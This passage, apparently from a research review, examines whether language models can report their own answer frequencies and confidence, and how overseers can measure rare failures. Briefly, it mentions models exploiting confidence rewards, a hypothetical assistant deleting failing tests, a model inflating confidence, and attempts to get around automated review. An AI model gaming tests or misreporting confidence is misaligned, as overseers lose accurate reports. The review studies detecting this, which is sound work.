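where q(x) is the target probability and f(x) is the share of the *other* answers in the group that equal x. Suppose 43 of 64 flips are heads. For each of those, 42 of the other 63 flips are also heads, so it earns 2(0.005 − 0.667) = −1.32, while each tails earns 2(0.995 − 0.317) = 1.36. Training therefore makes tails more common until the shares match the target. (A single score for the whole group would teach nothing, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's, which would leave zero for every flip.) After training, the probability of heads was 4.1%, which is much closer to 0.5% but still eight times too high.

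Models do somewhat better when they can see their earlier draws. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every test when each draw came from a separate request. They had modest success when they produced many draws in one reply, where they could correct the running totals. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B could judge quite well whether a list of 100 coin flips from a Python program matched a stated probability. When it judged lists it had generated itself, it often matched them to a higher probability than the one it had aimed for. So it could detect its own bias by reading the results, as in the SelfReflect experiment.

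*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, an overview by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), concludes that the gap undermines any system that uses stated probabilities as a stand-in for sampling behaviour. That warning is justified, but the gap is not a failure of self-knowledge, because the 70% in Jang and colleagues' experiment describes the distribution in the prompt. Nobody asked GPT-4o how often it would choose A, and the accurate answer would have been 100%. A model could know that it always chooses A and still be unable to choose it only 70% of the time.

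### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Suppose the Lyon model did report 60%. That figure might come from general knowledge, for instance that language models often name the largest city in a region. Anyone with the same knowledge could have made the same prediction. A model has privileged access only if its report draws on information about itself that an outside observer with the same general knowledge would lack.

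The usual test compares how well model A predicts its own behaviour with how well model B predicts A's behaviour from the same information. A should do better if it has privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes an influential version that Felix Binder and colleagues ran in 2024. Binder's group fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. They also fine-tuned other models on the same facts about the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted themselves better than the others predicted them, and the group concluded that the models had privileged access.

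Song and colleagues point out that A can predict its own replies better than B does even if A does not introspect. Suppose A predicts its reply by estimating what a good reply would be. Its actual reply depends on the same estimate, so the prediction will tend to match. B was trained differently and would estimate a good reply differently, so its predictions about A will be less accurate. A fairer comparison would be with a model very similar to A, such as one with the same design and training text but different random starting weights.

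They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, including such twins, and gave them no training in self-prediction. In one experiment, a model saw the start of a text and two possible next words, w₁ and w₂. Its direct preference was

ln P(w₁) − ln P(w₂),

calculated from its token probabilities. The researchers also asked which word was the better continuation and measured how strongly the model favoured each answer. They then correlated the stated preferences of each model with the direct preferences of every model, including itself. A second experiment did the same for pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

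A model's stated preferences matched the token probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, so they contained real information. But once the researchers controlled for similarity, the stated preferences matched the model's own token probabilities no better than those of other models. This was also true among the largest models. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's stated preferences and its own token probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

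This is good evidence against privileged access in these tasks, and the control for similarity makes it more convincing than a simple comparison of two models. However, the prompts asked which sentence was better English or which word was a better continuation, not what the model itself would write. A model with access to its own probabilities might not have used them because the question seemed to be about English.

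### The evidence from 2026

*Me, Myself, and π* reports that, without any fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did across its tasks (p = 0.021), which included the word predictions and ethical dilemmas mentioned earlier. This addresses the objection to Binder's experiment that the ability might appear only after special training. The objection about similarity remains, because the researchers compared each model with the others in the set without controlling for how alike they were.

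The ethical dilemmas come closest to a question about answer frequency. The researchers estimated how likely a model was to choose each action after reasoning, using ten runs. They then asked it, without letting it reason, for the probabilities of its eventual choice, and separately had it solve the dilemma immediately. For GPT-5.2, the predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate answers were. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

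KL = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the probability of an action after reasoning and q is the probability in the prediction or immediate answer.

This measure penalizes overconfidence so heavily that caution alone could produce the improvement. Suppose a model chooses action A in 70% of reasoned runs. An immediate answer that assigns A a probability of 99% has a divergence of 0.78, while an uninformative prediction of 50% has a divergence of 0.08. If asking about a future choice just makes the model hedge, it will appear to predict itself better. Comparing the model's predictions with a constant prediction of 50% would show how much of the gain comes from self-knowledge.

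Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. They trained models to predict how often an edit would change an answer, then had them predict each other. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but self-prediction had an advantage when they compared Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that general ability matters at least as much as being the model in question. The test therefore can't rule out privileged access, since a stronger model can out-predict a weaker one that has some privileged access to its own behaviour. The controlled experiment on temperature is further evidence against privileged access, because models judged their own temperature no more accurately than another model's.

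The positive and negative findings are compatible if models have only weak access to their own behaviour, or have access to only some kinds of it. None of these studies found that a model could reliably state its own answer frequencies without being trained to, let alone state them more accurately than a nearly identical model could.

### What a single pass could reveal

A model that must report a number immediately can't run itself 100 times and count how often it gives each answer. It also can't read its own token probabilities, because the last layer produces them, after the layers that could have used them. Ackerman (2025) suggests in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that the model might have access to something earlier in the network that correlates with those probabilities. When a network processes a new token, it can draw on the activations that most of its layers computed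 for earlier tokens. If those activations already favour Lyon slightly over Geneva, later layers could use that difference to produce a number.

Ackerman tested whether models use such a signal with a game in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. The aim was to get as many right answers as possible between them. For models that provided token probabilities, Ackerman measured the entropy of their answers to the same multiple-choice questions outside the game:

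H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and 1.10 when three answers are equally likely. In the Lyon case it is 0.90. Most of these models passed more often on questions where their entropy was high, even after Ackerman controlled for signs of difficulty such as the length of the question. The correlation was nearly 0.5 for the best model.

Information about the spread of a model's answers can therefore influence its decisions. But a decision to pass needs only a rough signal, such as "unsure", and that signal may reflect the chance of being right, which tends to be lower when the answers vary. To report that it gives an answer 60% of the time, the model would also need to have learned which percentage matches each strength of the signal. Ordinary training gives it little reason to learn this, because the texts it learns from rarely record how often that model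 gives an answer, but the reinforcement learning that Zeng and colleagues used does.

A second game tests whether a model can anticipate a particular answer. A researcher shows it a multiple-choice question from an earlier test, tells it that its answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. The model can't see its earlier answer, so it has to work out what that answer probably was to avoid it. The new wording alone changes some answers, so in the control the researcher tells the model that its response "was lost in transmission". Several recent models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than in the control.

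The models might have done this by choosing at random or picking something implausible. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* tested these explanations on four models. When the models changed an answer, they switched to their original second choice in 44% to 73% of cases, which rules out picking implausible options. But Gemini 2.0 Flash's and Grok 3's answers also became more random, so these models may just have added noise. GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's answers became less random, which fits self-prediction better.

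*Me, Myself, and π* suggests how such predictions could arise without special training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary words. They then asked, "What will my first word likely be?", which was not in the training data. The model tended to name the right word. It had apparently learned to link the prompt with the word, and the same link worked for predicting its reply.

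This mechanism reproduces an answer without revealing how often the model gives it. If the Lyon model predicts its answer by producing one, then at temperature 1 the prediction matches a later answer with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%. If it always predicted Lyon, it would be right 60% of the time. Neither procedure requires the network to represent the 60% figure in a form it could report.

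Estimating how often it gives an answer is even harder for a model that reasons first, because that frequency depends on chains of reasoning that a single forward pass doesn't produce. At best, the model could have learned to estimate which answers its reasoning usually reaches.

### What a wrong report shows

When a reported number doesn't match how often the model gives the answer, the model may not know that frequency, or the number may refer to something else. The wording of the question sometimes shows which. Zeng and colleagues asked about repeated runs, and Opus 4.7 explained its 0.92 by writing that max() was the idiomatic and most common choice. It understood the question but didn't know its own frequency, and answered from knowledge of how programmers usually write. Rewording the question to ask how often the feature would appear if the model "sampled an answer to this question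 many times" barely changed average scores on such questions (0.770 compared with 0.767), so an unclear question is unlikely to be the main problem.

A question like "How likely is your answer?" can refer to how often the model gives that answer or to how likely the answer is to be correct. Researchers could test which one the model's reply reflects by comparing groups of questions on which frequency and accuracy differ. In a hypothetical example, the model answers each question in the first group the same way in every run, but only half of those answers are right. In the second group, its most common answer to each question appears in half of the runs and is nearly always right.

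| What the report follows | Average report, first group | Average report, second group |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model gives the answer | 100% | 50% |
| How likely the answer is to be right | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Neither | about the same in both | about the same in both |

If a model reported 50% for the first group and nearly 100% for the second, it would be wrong about its frequencies in both, but the errors would not show whether it knew those frequencies. The researchers could test this by asking the same model how often it would give each answer in 100 new conversations. If the figures changed to 100% and 50%, the model already knew its frequencies when it gave the first figures. If they stayed the same, the model would either lack that knowledge or be unable to express it as a number.

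## What an honest report would have to match

If the Lyon model outputs "70%" and the number is wrong, the output may be a mistake or a lie. The criteria for each depend on what the number refers to.

| What the 70% refers to | The report is accurate if the model | The report is a lie if the model |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model says Lyon | says Lyon in 70% of runs under the conditions in question | expects a different rate and conceals it |
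| How strongly the model believes Lyon is right | has a credence of 70% in Lyon | has a different credence and conceals it |
| How often the model stands by Lyon | keeps Lyon in 70% of runs when it gets the choice in question | expects a different rate and conceals it |

The reported 70% is wrong as a frequency, because the model answers "Lyon" in 60% of runs. The report is a mistake if 70% was the model's best estimate, and a lie if its estimate was 60% and it gave the higher figure to seem more certain.

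A stated 70% can accurately report a credence even if the engraver was born in Geneva. The credence may fit the facts badly, or the figure may misdescribe the credence, but only the second error makes the report untrue.

Lin and colleagues define an honest model as one that can express in words everything it represents internally and doesn't misrepresent any of its internal states. Their definition leaves out intention, which most people consider essential to lying. If training has raised a model's stated figures without changing its credences, the model misrepresents its states whenever it gives a figure. It isn't honest by that definition, but calling it a liar would imply a motive it may not have. If a model has no internal state for the number to describe, its report can be inaccurate but can't be a lie.

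### Calibrated by imitation

A report can be well calibrated against the facts without being faithful to the model's own state or behaviour. Lin and colleagues' warning about imitation shows how, and Amanda Askell and colleagues made a similar point in 2021. Suppose a model has learned to give the answers and percentages that a well-calibrated historian would give. The answers it gives at 70%, such as "Lyon, 70%", are right 70% of the time, even if everything else the network has learned about the engraver points to Geneva.

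Copying human confidence stops working where the model's abilities differ from those of the people it copies. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse at multiplying three small numbers. Lin and colleagues therefore tested it on arithmetic, where copying people would make it far too sure. They trained it to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, then gave it questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The mean squared error of its stated confidence was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for always giving the constant figure that had worked best in training. On multiplication and division, its error was 0.155, no better than the constant figure's 0.153.

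Faithfulness requires a measure of the model's own confidence. A common score, which *MetaFaith* (2025) takes from earlier work by Gal Yona and colleagues, is

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|,

where the response makes N assertions, dec is how certain an assertion sounds and conf is the model's internal confidence in it. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, measure conf by sampling more responses and counting how many don't contradict the assertion. For Lyon this gives 60%. A flat statement that the engraver was born in Lyon sounds 100% certain and scores 0.6, while "70% likely" scores 0.9.

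A model that always sounded certain would score well on questions where its samples agree. Researchers therefore average the scores within each of ten confidence bands, then average those ten results. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), a result of 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence, and 1 means the two match perfectly.

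This literature calls conf the model's intrinsic confidence or its belief, but Eikema and colleagues measure something close to how often the model gives an answer. The difference matters for the model that Wagner and Abend describe, which has 60% credence in its best answer and gives that answer every time. It would get a faithfulness score of 0.6 for saying "60%", which is its exact credence, and a perfect score for saying "100%".

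### The same wrong answer in every run

Suppose the engraver was born in Geneva, but a model names Lyon in every run. If the model reports 100%, the figure is exactly right as the frequency of that answer, but a user who asked how likely the answer is will almost certainly take it as the chance that Lyon is correct.

Whether the model has been dishonest depends on its credence. If its credence is 60%, the model has answered a question the user didn't ask, and it should have said 60% or given both figures and explained each. If its credence is also close to 100%, the report is sincere but the belief is wrong. Comparing the report with the model's state would then show no mismatch, so only outside evidence could expose the error.

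Such cases are common. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a medical question-answering system, built mainly on the small model Qwen3-8B, that draws eight answers per question. On one set of exam questions, all eight answers agreed at once for 746 questions (59% of the set), and 100 of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Reporting 100% for each of the 746 answers would have given a Brier score of 0.134, not much worse than the 0.116 for reporting their true accuracy of about 87%. On the harder set, reporting 100% for each unanimous answer would have scored 0.79, against 0.17 for reporting 21%.

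The problem also occurs outside medicine and in other models. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented 1,700 questions to twelve models, each question in eight ways. Depending on the model, 12.1% to 27.0% of the questions got the same wrong answer all eight times. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed. The 48% is a rough figure because, as Althoubi points out, the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model versions.

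Increasing a model's size doesn't seem to eliminate errors that it repeats in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but errors that all the samples shared were about as frequent or slightly more so. A standard detector, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures their entropy, separated varying errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.88 for one Llama model. On shared errors its AUROC was 0.46, worse than guessing, because unanimous errors have zero entropy and many right answers don't.

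A different model can catch some of these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong in the same way every time. But some errors are shared by groups of models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found six problems on which a panel of four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of these were grading errors. In one of the others, all four models set up a physics problem the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, while the answer key had 3,536.

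Wang and colleagues tested the unanimous answers by searching for counter-evidence, showing it to the model and asking again. Between 14.0% and 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Some of the errors were therefore less secure than the agreement suggested, but an answer that doesn't change is only weakly supported by that fact. If 20% of the 100 wrong answers and 4% of the 646 right ones changed, 80 of the remaining 700 would still be wrong, which lowers the error rate only from 13.4% to 11.4%. Adding a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another let the system answer 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%.

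### Which signal best predicts correctness

Agreement can be wrong, so it matters whether a stated probability or a token probability is a better guide, and early studies disagreed about this. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge proposed answers and measured the probability the models gave to the token "True". In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues reported that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities. Later studies found cases where token probabilities or agreement did better.

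In Kim and Kang's partial explanation, the better predictor of correctness depends on where researchers read the token probabilities. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed. When read after a bare question, token probabilities predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When read inside the prompt that had produced the answers, they scored 0.757. This change of context clearly reversed the ranking in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

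Token probabilities become harder to interpret when a model reasons. Althoubi found that for one Qwen3 model, a higher token probability for the answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

For reasoning models, the most extensive comparison of stated confidence with agreement comes from Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They tested three open models on 17 tasks. The combined signal is the plain average of agreement and stated confidence. These are the average AUROCs for correctness:

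| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 run | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Combined, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Other sciences | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Stated confidence scored slightly higher than agreement at eight runs, and combining the two signals from two runs beat either signal alone from eight. The order varied by task. In law, agreement over eight runs scored 0.67 and stated confidence scored 0.59.

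*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found a larger advantage for stated confidence in two newer models. For Claude Sonnet 5, stated confidence scored 0.94 and agreement among three further answers scored 0.79. However, the study had only 99 questions, and each model got fewer than ten wrong. Rewording the request for a probability while holding the answer fixed moved the figures by 4 to 8 points on average.

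These results also suggest that a stated probability carries information about correctness that agreement between runs lacks. In mathematics, combining it with agreement over eight runs raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.88. If the stated probability were only a noisy estimate of the answer frequency, it should add little to a good measurement of that frequency. Eight runs measure the frequency only roughly, so this isn't decisive. The stated probability may also reflect other things, such as the readiness to commit that Kumaran proposed.

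A signal that ranks answers well can still be far off as a probability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Of the 87 that were well posed and still open, it resolved nine (10%), with computer-checked proofs, although its average forecast had been 62%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for saying 50% every time. Yet its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.71, and it resolved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70.

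The model's choice of problems probably exaggerated the gap. Choosing problems with high estimated chances of success tends to select overestimates, so the model might have been less overconfident about problems someone else had chosen.

Recent models do better on questions with known answers, though unevenly. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence for nearly all its answers and was correct about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated unless the evidence was buried. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a human tester was the best-calibrated participant, and the average calibration error fell from 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 11 for Sonnet 4.5 and 10 for Sonnet 4.6.

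### Rewarding a match with the facts

Training might determine what a bare "70%" refers to, even if nothing in the number itself does, because the developer has to choose an event to score it against. If that event is the answer being correct, the trained model's number should report the probability that its answer is correct.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained models this way by combining the usual reward for a right answer with a proper scoring rule for the stated confidence. With the Brier score, the reward is

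R = c − (p − c)²,

where p is the stated probability and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward works out as

q² − (p − q)².

For any given answer, the highest reward is q², which the model gets by reporting p = q, so it does best by choosing the answer with the highest q. If Lyon has a 50% chance, Geneva 30% and Turin 20%, the highest available rewards are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the best output is "Lyon, 50%".

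Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, "Lyon, 50%" would lose 0.25, and the model could avoid any loss by naming the Moon and reporting 0%. If the reward for a right answer were halved, any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right would still earn less than naming the Moon. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* shows that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

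The same reward can be derived from a model's choice of whether to answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a model that answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and averages its reward over all thresholds. Suppose a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t and abstaining scores 0. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, a model that reports p answers whenever t is below p, so its average reward is p − p²/2 if its answer is right and −p²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − p)² and −p², the values of R. To make the right choice at every threshold, the model must therefore report the chance that Lyon is correct.

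Another method adjusts the token probabilities directly. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score that covers every confidence figure the model could write. The paper proves that the score is best when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to the true chance of being right. Such a model would report the same figure at any temperature.

Reinforcement learning can only reward figures that the model sometimes writes, which limits these methods in practice. If a model starts out writing 95% or 100% for almost everything, the training has few other figures to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this kind of problem with supervised training. That training reduced the Brier score on unfamiliar kinds of question from 0.312 to 0.228 when the researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities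 of the digits the model might write.

### Training on the model's own answers

Eikema and colleagues instead used agreement among a model's own answers as the target. They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions and measured how often the other samples agreed with each one. Another language model then added a matching hedge to the answer, such as "likely" for 60% agreement or "unlikely" for 30%, and they trained the original model on the rewritten answers. This raised a 13-billion-parameter model's faithfulness score from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the model to express its uncertainty without this training raised it only to 0.58. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

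This method is easy to apply because nobody has to know the right answers, but if all ten samples name the same wrong city, the training text will present that city as certain. The wording makes this worse, because "It is certain that the engraver was born in Lyon" is plainly a claim about the engraver. The training ties the hedge to how often the model gives an answer when sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, but a reader will still take it as the probability that the answer is true. Wording such as "I give this answer nearly every time" would accurately describe that frequency, and readers would understand it that way.

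Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B a similar skill and published the plan in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the training target for its stated confidence ranged from 5% if no answer was right to 95% if all ten were. Following the plan, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right. The model had been right all ten times on half of the 2,000 questions, so nearly all the remaining targets were 95%, and it learned to give 95% as its confidence regardless of the question. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

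Cacioli then removed the filter, a change that wasn't part of the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The trained model gave almost no figures other than 95% and 5%. Answers it put at 95% were right 77% of the time, and those it put at 5% were right 22% of the time, so the figures separated good answers from bad ones but were too extreme as probabilities. This result needs replication because Cacioli changed the method after seeing it fail.

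Despite the paper's title, its target isn't agreement, because someone has to mark the ten answers. A question that the model gets wrong in the same way every time has a target of 5%, where Eikema and colleagues' method would produce "certain". (Marking also explains why the ten-sample signal itself had an AUROC of 0.999. A count of right answers can hardly fail to predict right answers.)

The target isn't quite the chance that a particular answer is correct, either. It is the chance that the model will get the question right on a new attempt. Hu and colleagues list such estimates of competence separately from confidence in a claim, and in the Lyon case the numbers differ. Suppose the evidence supports Lyon, Geneva and Turin at 50%, 30% and 20%, and the model names them in 60%, 30% and 10% of runs. The chance that a new answer will be right is

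0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 41%.

The correct figure would be 60% for how often the model says Lyon, 50% for how likely Lyon is to be right, and 41% for how likely the model is to answer correctly next time.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general case for training models to be consistent with themselves. Developers usually score each response separately, and they argue that this misses failures that appear only when responses are compared, such as a model changing its answer to suit the user's opinion. They propose an objective that scores groups of responses together. It can also score how well a model's description of its behaviour matches what it does, which would cover a report of how often it says Lyon.

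Many kinds of consistency require no outside source of truth, but the paper notes that calibration does. The paper's version of calibration compares a stated probability with the model's accuracy over repeated answers, and the model can't grade those answers itself. Consistency training alone could therefore produce an accurate report of how often the model gives an answer, but not of how likely that answer is to be correct.

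Training can remove a mismatch between report and behaviour by changing either one. If the Lyon model reports 70% but says Lyon in 60% of runs, training could lower the report or make the model say Lyon more often. Pres and colleagues consider both kinds of change useful, because changing behaviour to fit a good description can improve a model. But making the model say Lyon more often would make its reported probability accurate without making the model better informed. In the extreme case, a model could always give the same answer to a given question and report 100%, which would make it perfectly consistent however many of its answers were wrong. Pres and colleagues recognise that degenerate solutions can satisfy a consistency score, and they recommend combining the score with ordinary training objectives.

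### Whether a trained number expresses an inner state

A weather service's computer can produce well-calibrated chances of rain without believing anything about the weather. A sceptic can say the same of a trained language model. The reward depends only on how the model's figures relate to outcomes, so a model could earn it either by consulting its own credence or by learning which kinds of question it usually gets wrong. In Lin and colleagues' training, for example, the target for each arithmetic question was GPT-3's average accuracy on questions of that type. They note that even "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low figure because most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model.

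An experiment in Podolak and Verma's *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) supports the sceptic. When DeepSeek R1-32B had to answer 270 questions without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56. This rose to 0.72 with about 200 tokens of reasoning. With much longer reasoning it came close to 0.88, the AUROC for the entropy of ten sampled answers. A separate model given only the reasoning text could reconstruct similar confidence levels. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to read out, and that its percentage summarises the alternatives it has written down.

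That conclusion goes too far. The separate model's success shows that the text contains enough information to produce the figure, but DeepSeek may also have drawn on its activations. A poor report doesn't prove that there was nothing to report, either. In Cacioli's experiment, Gemma's stated confidence before any training predicted correctness barely better than chance, but a probe on its activations predicted it with an AUROC of up to 0.84, so the network had information that its reports didn't use.

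There is also direct evidence that an internal state underlies stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined activations at the line break after a model's answer, before the model had written its confidence number. These activations explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities could explain. But the state that produces the number may not be the one that best tracks whether the answer is correct. Cacioli cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the signals for calibration and for stated confidence lie in unrelated directions inside the network.

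Researchers could check whether training links a model's report to its choices by testing whether both respond to new evidence. The Lyon model reports 70% but pays for a ticket on Lyon only at prices below €50. Suppose training against correctness lowers its report to 50%, and it then sees a letter suggesting that the engraver grew up in Lyon. If its report rises to 80% and it starts paying up to €80, a single state probably guides both, and the report is a good candidate for an expression of belief. If the report rises but the model still refuses to pay more than €50, the report may be well calibrated, but it doesn't describe what the model acts on.

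## What an overseer can learn from the report

An overseer is someone who decides what a model may do, such as a user choosing whether to rely on an answer or a company choosing whether to release the model. The useful reading of a reported probability depends on which decision the overseer is making.

Suppose a publisher asks the Lyon model for the engraver's birthplace. Correcting a printed mistake would cost €200 and checking an archive first would cost €50, so the check is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds 25%. The publisher therefore needs a correctness credence. Half of the answers for which the model reports 70% are wrong, so printing without a check would cost €100 on average. The frequency with which the model outputs "Lyon" is irrelevant here. Under greedy decoding it would be 100%, and a publisher who took that as the chance of being right would skip the archive.

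Suppose the publisher has 1,000 such questions and gives a researcher any that the model declines to answer. To plan the researcher's time, the publisher needs to know the model's disposition to abstain. If the model abstains in 10% of runs when it has the option, about 100 questions will reach the researcher. Even a perfectly calibrated report wouldn't give this number, because a model can abstain much more or less often than its chance of being wrong would justify.

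A company about to release a model needs to know how often the model will misbehave on the prompts people will actually send, with the settings, hidden instructions and tools of the released product.

| Decision | What the overseer needs | How to check a report of it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to rely on an answer | Correctness credence | Grade many answers and compare the results with the stated probabilities |
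| Whether the model will hand over a task | Disposition | Offer the model the chance and count how often it takes it |
| Whether misbehaviour is rare enough for release | Frequency in use | Count cases in realistic conversations, then again after release |

Grading works only where someone can find out the right answer, and offering a choice tests only the situations someone thought to set up. Counting misbehaviour can take very many runs.

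### A behaviour that occurs once in 2,000 runs

Suppose a coding assistant deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program in 1 of every 2,000 runs. Over 100,000 runs a day, this happens about 50 times a day. If the company tries the assistant 500 times before release, the probability that it sees no case at all is

(1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.78.

The same formula shows how high the rate could be after 500 clean runs. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating counts from samples, uses the rate at which an empty sample would still have a 10% chance. With the more common choice of 5%, the upper bound is

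r = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.6%.

Zero cases in 500 runs is therefore compatible with about 600 cases a day. The company would need about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and about 50,000 to estimate the rate with a standard error of a fifth of its value.

Researchers can easily misread an empty result. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) set a tool to fail at random at preset rates. At the three lowest rates, all 0.1% or less, the tool never failed in any of 90 groups of 50 runs. About 88 of those groups should have had no failures by chance alone, but a researcher who didn't calculate this could mistake the result for a change in the model's behaviour.

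A self-report in whole percentages is useless for such a behaviour. The true rate is 0.05%, so the most accurate figure the model could give is 0%. That would also be the most accurate figure for a behaviour that never happens and for one that happens 0.4% of the time, or 400 times a day.

The Brier score would hardly penalise the rounding, since reporting 0% instead of 0.05% adds only 0.00000025 to the expected score. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use a loss that depends on the ratio of the true rate p to the estimate q:

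D = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is exact, 1.4 when it is ten times too high, and 6.7 when it is ten times too low. It grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero. A developer could score self-reports this way if the model gave odds such as "1 in 2,000", but would first need a good measurement of p. Zeng and colleagues scored reports against five runs, and a batch of five would contain a deleted test only 0.25% of the time. Training on such batches would nearly always reward a report of 0%.

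### Estimating rates that are too low to count

Instead of waiting for a rare failure, researchers can make it common and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, they draw texts from an altered model that fails more often, and weight each failure by how likely the original model was to write the same text. Suppose the altered coding assistant deletes the test in 50 of 500 runs, and each of those 50 texts is 200 times less likely under the original model. The estimated rate for the original is

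(50 × 1/200) / 500 = 0.05%,

which is 1 in 2,000, from the same 500 runs that would probably have shown nothing.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples by steering models' activations towards harmful answers. They also showed why single answers are misleading. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B at first gave harmful answers to more of the requests than Llama did, but after 1,000 samples per request Llama had overtaken it.

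Developers often train a model specifically to make a failure rarer, and success makes the remaining rate harder to measure. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, write that "zero is not a rate". They give the example of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a share of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic review. Their own method compares the token probabilities before and after the training, then reverses the change and continues past the original model until failures are common. If a share P* of runs fail at the amplified setting α*, the estimate for a weaker setting β is

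P(β) = P* · exp((β − α*)s),

where s is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. For example, if 5% of runs fail at the amplified setting and each step back divides the rate by ten (s = 2.3), two steps back gives 0.05%. The slope comes from how the probabilities of the failing texts change with the setting, so one batch of about 1,000 labelled runs is enough.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. One was about an eighth of the true rate. All the tests used a small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code. The method also needs the full token probabilities of both versions of the model, which outsiders often can't get.

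These methods improve on a self-report because they measure the model's output distribution instead of asking the model to describe it. But someone still has to specify the failure in advance. Importance sampling can also miss a kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces, even if the original model produces it.

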